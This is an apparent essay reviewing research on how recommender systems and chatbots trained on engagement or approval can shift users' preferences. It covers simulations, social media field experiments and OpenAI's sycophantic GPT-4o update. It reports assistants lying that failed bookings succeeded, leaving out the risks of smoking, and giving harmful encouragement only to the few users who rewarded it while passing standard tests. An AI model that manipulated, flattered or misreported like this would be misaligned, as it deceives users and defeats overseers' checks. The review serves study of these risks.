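Some people sent chain letters repeatedly. VanArsdale thinks the habit may start when someone has good or bad luck soon after a letter arrives. If so, the letter helped create a lasting willingness to copy, which would also help later letters spread. But his evidence is a few interviews and his own experience of who passed on jokes at the office, and the repeat senders may simply have been superstitious already. Repeated copying can also come from repeated rewards, as when likes encourage people to post moral outrage.

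Preferences can spread between animals through ordinary learning. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes bumblebees that copy the foraging preferences of others in their hive. The bees seem to learn that other bees are a sign of food, and then to like whatever they find those bees on. When experimenters paired other bees with a bitter substance instead, the learners avoided whatever those bees were on. A bee that learns to like blue flowers in this way doesn't necessarily do more than other bees to pass the preference on.

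To test this in people, researchers could borrow a method that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, in which newcomers gradually replace the members of a group. They might teach some groups, chosen at random, to enjoy an unfamiliar kind of music and to enjoy introducing others to it, and teach other groups only to enjoy the music. They would then replace the original members one at a time until none remained, without asking anyone to recommend anything. If the wish to introduce others helps the liking for the music last, more of the final members should like it in the groups that learned both. The newcomers would need several sessions with each group because, as Singh and colleagues note, people seem to need repeated exposure before a trait becomes stable.

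## Why systems trained on user response may gain by changing users

The people who wrote chain letters seldom learned which wording worked best. Companies that run recommender systems can quickly learn what works, because they record how users respond and train the software to increase engagement, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. The software can do this by predicting better what users already like, or by changing what they like so that they become easier to satisfy.

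Suppose a news app shows someone a varied mix of articles and gets an average of 0.2 clicks per session. It could show them mostly football instead. They find this dull at first and average only 0.1 clicks, but after ten sessions they have come to like football, and they average 0.5 clicks from then on.

| Sessions counted | Clicks with varied articles | Clicks with mostly football |
|---|---|---|
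| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 50 | 10 | 21 |

Pushing football loses one click over the first ten sessions and then gains 0.3 per session, so it breaks even after about 13 sessions. Training the app on total clicks over ten sessions therefore favors variety, but training it on total clicks over 50 favors football, even if nobody at the company cares about football or knows that tastes are changing.

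Pushing football can get more clicks even if it drives many users away. If half the users quit after the tenth session, the app still averages 11 clicks per original user over 50 sessions, against 10 with varied articles. But the new taste has to last. If it wore off after three sessions and users went back to 0.2 clicks per session, pushing football would never get more clicks than showing varied articles.

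### Simulated recommenders

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a toy news site to test whether the training method could matter even when the goal stayed the same. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict the next click, with no reward for anything later. At each step one user visited, the recommender put an article at the top of the page, and the user clicked on something. Seeing a topic at the top always made that type of user more interested in it. The more users liked the top article, the more often they came back.

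The researchers then trained 20 of these recommenders side by side, and every ten steps they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The recommenders became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, nearly all visits usually came from a single type of user.

A recommender that happened to narrow its users' interests probably had more predictable users ten steps later, so it scored well and the procedure copied it. This did not require training any single recommender on distant results. A company does something similar when it tries several versions of its software for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks.

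Krueger and colleagues built the news site so that users' interests would shift under any recommender. They found that selecting among recommenders made the shift larger, but only once accuracy passed 60%. They also tried repeatedly moving each recommender between copies of the site, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the news site.

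*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders trained on the next step alone with ones trained on a whole sequence of steps. Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130°. At each step the user picked an item from a list, usually one close to their taste. Their taste then moved towards whatever the lists seemed likely to satisfy, though their existing taste limited this shift. Users whose taste was near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

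The table shows how much the chosen items were worth to users, judged by three different sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Trained on next step | Trained on whole sequence | Whole sequence, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes they would have had after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

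Training on the whole sequence got the most engagement by moving users to tastes far from their original ones. The items they ended up choosing were worth nothing by those original tastes. The penalty added the second and third rows to the training score with the same weight as the first, so moving users somewhere they wouldn't originally have liked lowered the score. It kept shifts small and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

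A real company can't look up its users' tastes, so the researchers trained a model to infer tastes from past choices and used it for both the training and the penalty. The recommender scored a total of 15.52 on the three measures, almost as high as the 16.05 it got with perfect knowledge of how tastes change. Without the penalty, the total was 3.36. However, the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender gains by pushing users, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways. Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for having no recommender, since hardly anyone picks articles at random.

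*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) later proved a general version of the football example. It considers a user who has two possible sets of preferences and can't switch back after changing. Each moment is scored by the preferences the user has at that moment. If the highest possible long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, changing the user is the best policy once the training horizon is long enough. In the football example, these averages are 0.5 after the change and 0.2 without it.

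Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out slow methods of changing people and removes the reward for others, but it also leaves out harms that appear later. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the site less next month, so training on the next click rewards it even though training over the next month might not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

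Software can also change tastes when nothing in its training rewards the change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses an algorithm that treats tastes as fixed, in a model where users drift towards whatever it recommends. The more the algorithm repeats what has worked instead of trying alternatives, the more it can polarise users. A company could therefore see tastes shift on its own site as a side effect, without any incentive behind the shift.

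A system can also push people by showing them content they disagree with, rather than more of what they like. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which seeing opposing political views made users more extreme, as one study of social media had found. A simple system trained by trial and error learned to exploit this effect and polarised the simulated users.

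Real users can respond by using the app less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that what they read affects them and who cut back accordingly. These users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still get some benefit from the platform. This strategy only works for people who realise that the platform is changing their opinions, which is harder when the change is slow.

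### Assistants trained on approval

Companies can also train conversational AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, on users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, another language model simulated the users and rated replies thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained the assistant to produce more replies like the highly rated ones.

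Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing, and agreed with political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, because admitting the error tended to get a thumbs down.

In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked 100 random conversations would find two with such users on average, and 13% of the time it would find none. The trained assistant scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

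Fixing this was harder than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but it backfired in the booking task, where the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

Most of this catered to wants that users already had. A user who asked for encouragement to steal wanted to steal before the conversation began. Williams and colleagues came closest to changing users in a task where the simulated user hadn't decided whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and they measured only what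 the simulated users did, so the result doesn't show whether those users came to want cigarettes.

They also tried training on feedback over as many as ten turns instead of one or two. Harm didn't increase much, but the training was so unstable that this is weak evidence about whether longer horizons are safe.

Simulated users may exaggerate the problem. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares real and simulated people's conversations with AI models. Simulated people were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real people were less sycophantic than the models. Simulated people were also keener on forming a relationship with the model, however it responded. But real people and models still influenced each other. When either side talked more as if they had a relationship, the other tended to do so slightly more afterwards.

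The best evidence that this kind of training works on real users comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's assistant partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would get one. They added its predictions to a training score that already covered helpfulness and safety.

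They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them than the version with no weight on them, or about three more per 10,000 messages. Its tone became more bubbly, and it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. When the training went too far, the assistant started repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. These results don't show that users came to want anything new, since they may have liked bubbly replies all along.

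OpenAI used a similar signal to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

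Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the version based on the users' response. The update made several changes at once, including one to the assistant's memory of past conversations, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs data mattered by itself.

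OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that pleases people today and annoys them in a month. But if flattery gradually makes people want more of it, their satisfaction will stay high, and training on long-term satisfaction will reward the system for changing what they want.

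Users also seem to approve of some conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that a small share of Claude.ai conversations had the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret, and that users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. This may be a weakness of short-term ratings, or many people may like having someone else decide.

Later tests show that the tendency to agree too readily persists, although it varies a great deal. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to invite undeserved agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of undeserved agreement in every model, by about 7 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.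 A profile of somebody else made little difference. All 14 models now have successors, so the exact figures are already a little old.

The same study gives a reason not to attribute all flattery to human approval. In three large collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and often the agreement was deserved. When the user had made a mistaken moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. In a collection with raters from five countries, chosen to capture diverse values, it was −2.3, meaning that raters preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. Whether training on approval favours flattery therefore depends partly on whom a company asks and what it asks them to judge.

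A model can also learn to flatter without any users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write marking schemes for 20 admirable qualities, and the scheme for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They then trained a small model, using another AI as the marker. The trained model gave undeserved agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the schemes rewarded the opposite qualities. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce one.

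### When a particular idea would gain

None of these studies shows that training on user response favours a particular idea over its rivals. They support the weaker claim that such training favours users who are easy to please. The football in the example could just as well have been astrology or true crime. Training would favour one of these topics in particular only if adopting it made people easier to please than they would otherwise be.

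Users with some tastes are probably easier to please. Carroll and colleagues suggested in a 2022 paper that there may be more content to satisfy some tastes than others, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. A football fan has something new to read every day, while a lover of Finnish epic poetry soon runs out. The belief that people should spend less time on their phones makes its holders hard to please, so training on user response would tend to work against it. A creed whose holders recruit others in person but use their phones like everyone else would gain nothing from the training, however well it spread by other means.

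To show that training had favoured an idea, researchers would need evidence for each link in a chain:

- Adopting the idea makes people respond more, as opposed to responsive people being the ones who adopt it.
- What the system shows or says affects how many people adopt the idea or keep it.
- The training registers the extra response, through a long horizon or through selection among versions.
- The idea ends up with more holders than it would have had under a system trained differently.

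Meta's hearts may be one case. Han and colleagues noticed that hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation, including "AI bonding". Suppose that ordinary users leave a heart on one message in 1,000, and that people who believe the assistant cares about them leave one on one message in 100. If 1% of users came to believe this, and they sent as many messages as anyone else, total hearts would rise by 9%. A gain of that size would be easy to see in a test like Meta's, and training on hearts would then favour replies that encouraged the belief.

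These rates are invented, though, and nobody has measured the real ones. Affectionate people may seek out such conversations and also leave hearts on all kinds of replies. Meta could check by randomly assigning users to an assistant trained on hearts or one trained without them, then asking both groups a few months later whether they think the assistant cares about them.

The other possible case is ideas that make people reject disagreement, whatever their other content. In the tests with invented users, the 14 models gave undeserved agreement to 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and to 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Human raters also preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement, so training on such ratings would probably strengthen the pattern.

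This fits uncomfortably well with the models of copying, in which attitudes that close people's minds outlast the others. If a sect taught its members to bristle at criticism, their AI assistants might criticise the sect less. That would help the sect more in keeping members than in recruiting them. But the tests measured how models reply to closed-minded people, not whether the replies keep real people closed-minded for longer. Someone who already ignores criticism from everyone may stay that way without a chatbot's support.

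### Which preferences should count

If a company's software could change its users' preferences, even a company that wanted only to serve those users would have to decide which preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing them to him gets a score of −100 under his present preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then rates each further showing at +100. Not showing him any gets a score of 0.

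Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories three times. If each showing is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is +100, so the system should convert him. The total is −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones.

Bob's original preferences don't always work well, though they seem the obvious ones to use. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, serving them would mean keeping him one, even if he began to lose interest. Sticking to original preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

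The 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a serious problem with each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards changing people so that later moments are easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Rewards almost any change that people end up approving |
| Original preferences | Can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to hate |
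| Preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on these, and can still push them in unwanted directions |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | Often allows little beyond doing nothing |
| Preferences at the next moment only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
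| Every set of preferences the person might come to have, none of which may fare worse than if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

The last option, which sounds the safest, would let a tutor teach someone to read if that person would be glad of it both before and after learning. In Bob's case it allows only leaving him alone, because his two sets of preferences conflict on everything else.

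People often understand a choice better afterwards, which is a reason to judge a change by their final preferences, but the change may also have altered the standard they judge it by. Bob's final preferences favour converting him, even if the system shows him conspiracy theories only once, because he is already a believer when he gives his verdict. According to the 2024 paper, the usual way of training assistants on human ratings is similar, since people rate an answer after reading it and an answer that persuades them can get a higher rating.

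Asking users after a year whether they were happy with their assistant would have the same flaw. If the assistant had taught someone to value constant reassurance, they would judge it by how much reassurance it gave and rate it highly. Regret is better evidence than approval, because someone who wishes they had never started using the assistant rejects the change despite any effect it had on their standards. Asking people in advance which changes they would welcome also helps, though someone who has never played the piano can't say how much they might come to love it.

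The scores alone can't show which changes are good. Someone who takes up jogging may hate it at first and love it later, which gives the same pattern of scores as Bob and the conspiracy theories. Yet most people would be glad that a friend had pushed them to start jogging.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may change people, without first deciding which of their preferences are right. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system with those they would have under some baseline, and caps both the change in any single step and the total change. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, the comparison can use choices instead. For example, a news app could show the same menu of 20 articles every few months to its users and to similar people who don't use it, then check whether the users' picks had changed more.

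The caps still need a baseline, and the right one depends on the person's culture and stage of life. A 14-year-old's tastes will change a lot over a year with or without an app. Caps on individuals could also miss changes that matter only when many people make them together. In the model of conformity described earlier, a tiny increase in everyone's liking for a trait could tip the whole population into adopting it. A cap loose enough to let an app introduce someone to jogging would probably also let it make that tiny change in everyone at once.

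## Field experiments on social media feeds

Simulations suggest that software trained to increase engagement could get more of it by changing its users, but the programmer decides how simulated users change. Field experiments alter what real people see on social media and measure what they do and think afterwards. Most of these experiments were about political polarisation, so researchers usually asked people for their opinions and only occasionally measured what people wanted.

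### Learning what gets likes

People who post on social media can see which posts get likes and shares, and may learn to write more like them. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether this happens with moral outrage, which they defined as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, along with blame or a wish to punish someone. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users of Twitter (now X) and trained software to recognise outrage in them. When the likes and shares someone got for outrage doubled, they expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The effect was larger among people with a shorter history of tweeting, as one would expect if people learn most at the start.

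The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much outrage they had recently expressed. They also checked that events affecting everyone on the same day didn't explain the result. But a quarrel within one group of users might still bring its members more likes one day and give them more to be angry about the next.

The researchers therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on a simulated version of Twitter. Each participant chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more often as they went on. But the researchers rewarded participants for collecting likes, so they may have learned which tweets earned likes without coming to want anything new.

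Participants also copied what they had just read. Those who had scrolled past 12 tweets, nine of them outraged, picked an outraged tweet first by odds of about five to one. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they posted, and found that readers consistently thought the posters were angrier than the posters said they were. People on the real Twitter may therefore copy more anger than the posters felt.

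A randomised experiment also found that a feed affects what people write. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users' own posts became less toxic, though perhaps only because they had fewer insults to answer. They also spent less time on the three sites and moved some of their browsing to other social media, so a company that hid toxic posts would probably lose advertising money.

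### What engagement ranking promotes

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 American users in February 2023. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely each user was to respond to them, for example by replying or lingering. For each user, the researchers took the algorithm's first ten tweets and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order.

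Political tweets chosen by the algorithm were more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 standard deviations) and expressed much more anger (by 0.75). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but its political choices lower (by 0.18).

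The algorithm promoted hostile political tweets even though users said they would have preferred different ones. This is some evidence that the algorithm hadn't changed users' tastes to match what it showed them. Many had probably been using it for years, and they still liked the political tweets it chose less than those in a plain list of recent tweets.

The tweets people say they want can be divisive too. Milli and colleagues made a third list from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because users had rejected tweets from their opponents and attacks on their own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side hardly changed.

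The study compared the lists at a single moment, so it can't show the effects of years of engagement ranking. Over time, the algorithm influences whom people follow and what those people write, which affects the chronological list too.

### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram, with Meta's cooperation, around the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months. These users saw noticeably different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

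*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users in the same three months. For about 11,000 of them, the researchers reduced how much they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Those sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the comparison group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight measures, and could rule out much smaller effects on most of them.

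This changed people's political reading less than it sounds. The comparison group saw about 267 posts a day. Only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user sees is political, and a little over half of that comes from like-minded sources. At those rates, participants would normally see about ten political posts a day from like-minded sources, and cutting them by just over a third would remove three or four. The true number removed was probably somewhat higher, because participants saw more political content than most users.

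Nyhan and colleagues also found that people whose feeds contained fewer like-minded posts became more likely to react to each one they saw. Three months of seeing less from their own side evidently didn't make them want it less, though the posts that still reached them may also have been unusually appealing.

Meta was changing Facebook's algorithm while these experiments ran. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. If that drop applied to the whole experiment,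 the algorithmic feed's share would have been only about 22% smaller than the chronological feed's without the emergency changes. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods only partly overlap. But Guess and colleagues were clearly comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that restricted misinformation more than usual.

### Later experiments on X

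Researchers working without the companies' help have since found effects on opinions. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For seven days, it moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. Each group had its own comparison group with unaltered feeds.

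People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Either true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. While scrolling, people who saw fewer of the posts also felt about five points less angry on another 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about five points angrier, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Engagement didn't change significantly.

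*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. It tested five alternative ways of ranking posts with 9,386 social media users recruited in 2024. The alternatives reduced polarisation without lowering engagement on the platforms.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks and paid them to stay on the assigned feed. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could study what happens when people start using it as well as when they stop.

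| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Moved to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

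Starting to use the algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Stopping had no detectable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

People who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with views much like those of long-term users, as we would expect if the algorithm had already affected the long-term users before the experiment began. But people who choose a chronological feed are older and better educated on average, and may differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they read. The results held after adjusting for the known differences.

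Changes in whom people followed could explain why turning off the algorithm made no difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began following them. Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the experiment, conservative accounts would have supplied 60% more of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm than in those of people who hadn't. People who stopped using the algorithm didn't unfollow the accounts they already followed. The final survey came at the end of the seven weeks, though, so we don't know how long the changes in opinion lasted.

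### Why the results differ

A short trial can easily miss a slow effect. Americans' dislike of the opposing party, compared with their feelings about their own, grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. If Facebook had caused all of this growth at a steady rate, three months would account for less than 0.01 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could not reliably detect an effect on this measure smaller than 0.019. Facebook can't have caused all of the growth, since much of it came before Facebook existed, but Nyhan and colleagues' null result is compatible with a slow effect that becomes large over time.

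Short-term effects do not always add up, however. Piccardi and colleagues compare their two-degree changes to about three years of the national trend. If each week with fewer hostile posts added another two degrees, people would move by more than the whole scale within a year. Most of the effect must therefore level off or fade, but the researchers surveyed people only the day after the experiment ended.

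Some attitudes are also harder to change than others. By the autumn of 2020, most Americans had firm opinions about Donald Trump and had been using Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't detect any effects Facebook had before the experiment, although newer users responded no differently. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current events, which people may hold less firmly than their party loyalties.

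The experiments also differed in what they changed. Piccardi and colleagues removed one kind of post and left the rest of the feed unchanged. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts, adds some untrustworthy ones and changes much else, so its effects might cancel each other out.

None of these experiments could measure what an algorithm does to a platform as a whole. Suppose 10 of every 100 political posts were hostile before a platform introduced engagement ranking. People learn that hostile posts do well, and the number rises to 20. The algorithm then favours those posts, so they make up 25 of every 100 that users see. If researchers move a few thousand people to a chronological feed, those people still see 20. The experiment finds a difference of 5, although the algorithm caused an increase of 15.

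Users in such an experiment also affect one another directly. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports an experiment on roughly a million Facebook users that varied the comments shown under posts. Comments from a few vocal people changed how later users engaged with the post. If a new feed makes some people comment more angrily, people in the comparison group will see those comments too, and the two groups will look more alike than they should.

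Recommender systems can also respond to an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on a video platform in which researchers altered at most one in 400 of each user's recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% during the week of the campaign and night-time use by nearly 15%, and people remained more engaged for several weeks. This happened because the recommender system adapted to the change. A system that learns from the people in an experiment might also change what it recommends to everyone else.

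A company could avoid much of this problem by changing the feed for whole towns or countries whose users mostly follow one another. The full effect might be smaller than experiments on individual users suggest, for instance if many users leave the platform when its posts get angrier.

Finally, someone's wants can change while their opinions stay the same. After three months on a different feed, a person might vote the same way and dislike the other party just as much, but care far more about politics and regularly try to convert their family. Surveys about parties and candidates would miss this change. The ranking of policy priorities that Gauthier and colleagues used comes closer to measuring it, because participants report what they want the government to deal with.

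### AI-generated posts

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X took place before AI-generated material became as common as it is now. In December 2026, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported on 43 million social media posts that its tool had scanned since mid-July. The tool flagged more than 18% of all the posts, and 42% of those on LinkedIn, as AI-generated (Cui, 2026, *Scrolling through ghosts*). These figures depend on the detector's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 5% of posts by people and missed none by AI, the true overall figure would be about 14%.

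The share may be much higher for people who have just joined a platform. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports a count by Kapwing, a video-editing software company. Of 10,742 videos that TikTok showed to new accounts, 59% were AI-generated, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. Established users may see a very different mix, because TikTok has little data on a new user's tastes.

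Both counts measure how common AI-generated content is, but not how it affects the people who see it. It could matter for selection even if readers respond to it as they do to other posts. Someone who wants a message to spread can have an AI system write a thousand versions and use the ranking algorithm to find the one that does best, whereas the people who rewrote chain letters tried one change at a time. Researchers could use a browser extension like Stalinski's to hide AI-generated posts from randomly chosen users for a few months, then compare those users' interests with everyone else's.

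### Which ideas gain

An idea can get more exposure without gaining holders. Liberal political activists supplied 13% of the posts in X's chronological feed and 16% in its algorithmic feed, while conservative activists supplied 8% and 11%. People who switched to the algorithmic feed increased the number of conservative activists they followed, but not the number of liberal activists.

Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring selection. But it comes from the accounts of only 556 people, and users of the chronological feed may already have followed all the liberal activists they liked. It also doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed, since some people may always have wanted posts like these but not come across them before. To find out, researchers could show people from both groups the same list of unfamiliar activists and see whether those who had used the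 algorithmic feed chose conservative activists more often.

It is also unclear which features of a political post help it in a ranked feed. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostile political tweets over other political tweets. The following year, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than non-political ones, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this is generally true, ranking by engagement favours political posts but gives hostile ones no further advantage. The two studies defined hostility differently, and X may have changed its algorithm between them.

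Ranking could also make a few accounts dominant regardless of what they stand for. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model of X to estimate what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. People would engage less on average, but they would spread their attention more evenly across the accounts they already follow. They concentrate on the accounts that similar users favour when the algorithm ranks their feed. An idea can then become very popular partly by luck, as with the messages that people copied on Facebook.

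For an idea to keep growing this way, the people who pick it up have to produce more of it. Stalinski's experiment shows that people who see less toxic content write less of it, and the size of that response determines whether the growth levels off. If 10% more toxic content in people's feeds leads them to write 4% more, other people see that extra 4% and write another 1.6%, and so on, until the total increase, including the original 10%, is about 17%. If they wrote 10% more instead, toxic content would keep growing until something else stopped it, such as people getting tired of it and leaving.

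## Trials of what chatbots do to people's wants and opinions

Researchers can alter every reply a chatbot gives, whereas they can rearrange the posts in a feed but not easily rewrite them. They can also randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot and ask them what they want before and afterwards. A few recent trials have done this, and they are the most direct tests yet of whether software can change people's preferences.

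### Setting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot's replies invited a relationship. The replies ranged from cold and formal to full of jokes, personal disclosures and claims to have feelings and experiences.

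Telling a model to be warm gives only rough control, and users can undo it by asking for a different manner. The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software adds at one of the layers:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

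λ sets how much of the vector to add to the old list. If the old list begins 0.4, −1.2 and the vector begins 0.2, 0.6, then with a λ of 0.5 the new list begins 0.5, −0.9. A negative λ makes the replies colder.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. They did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

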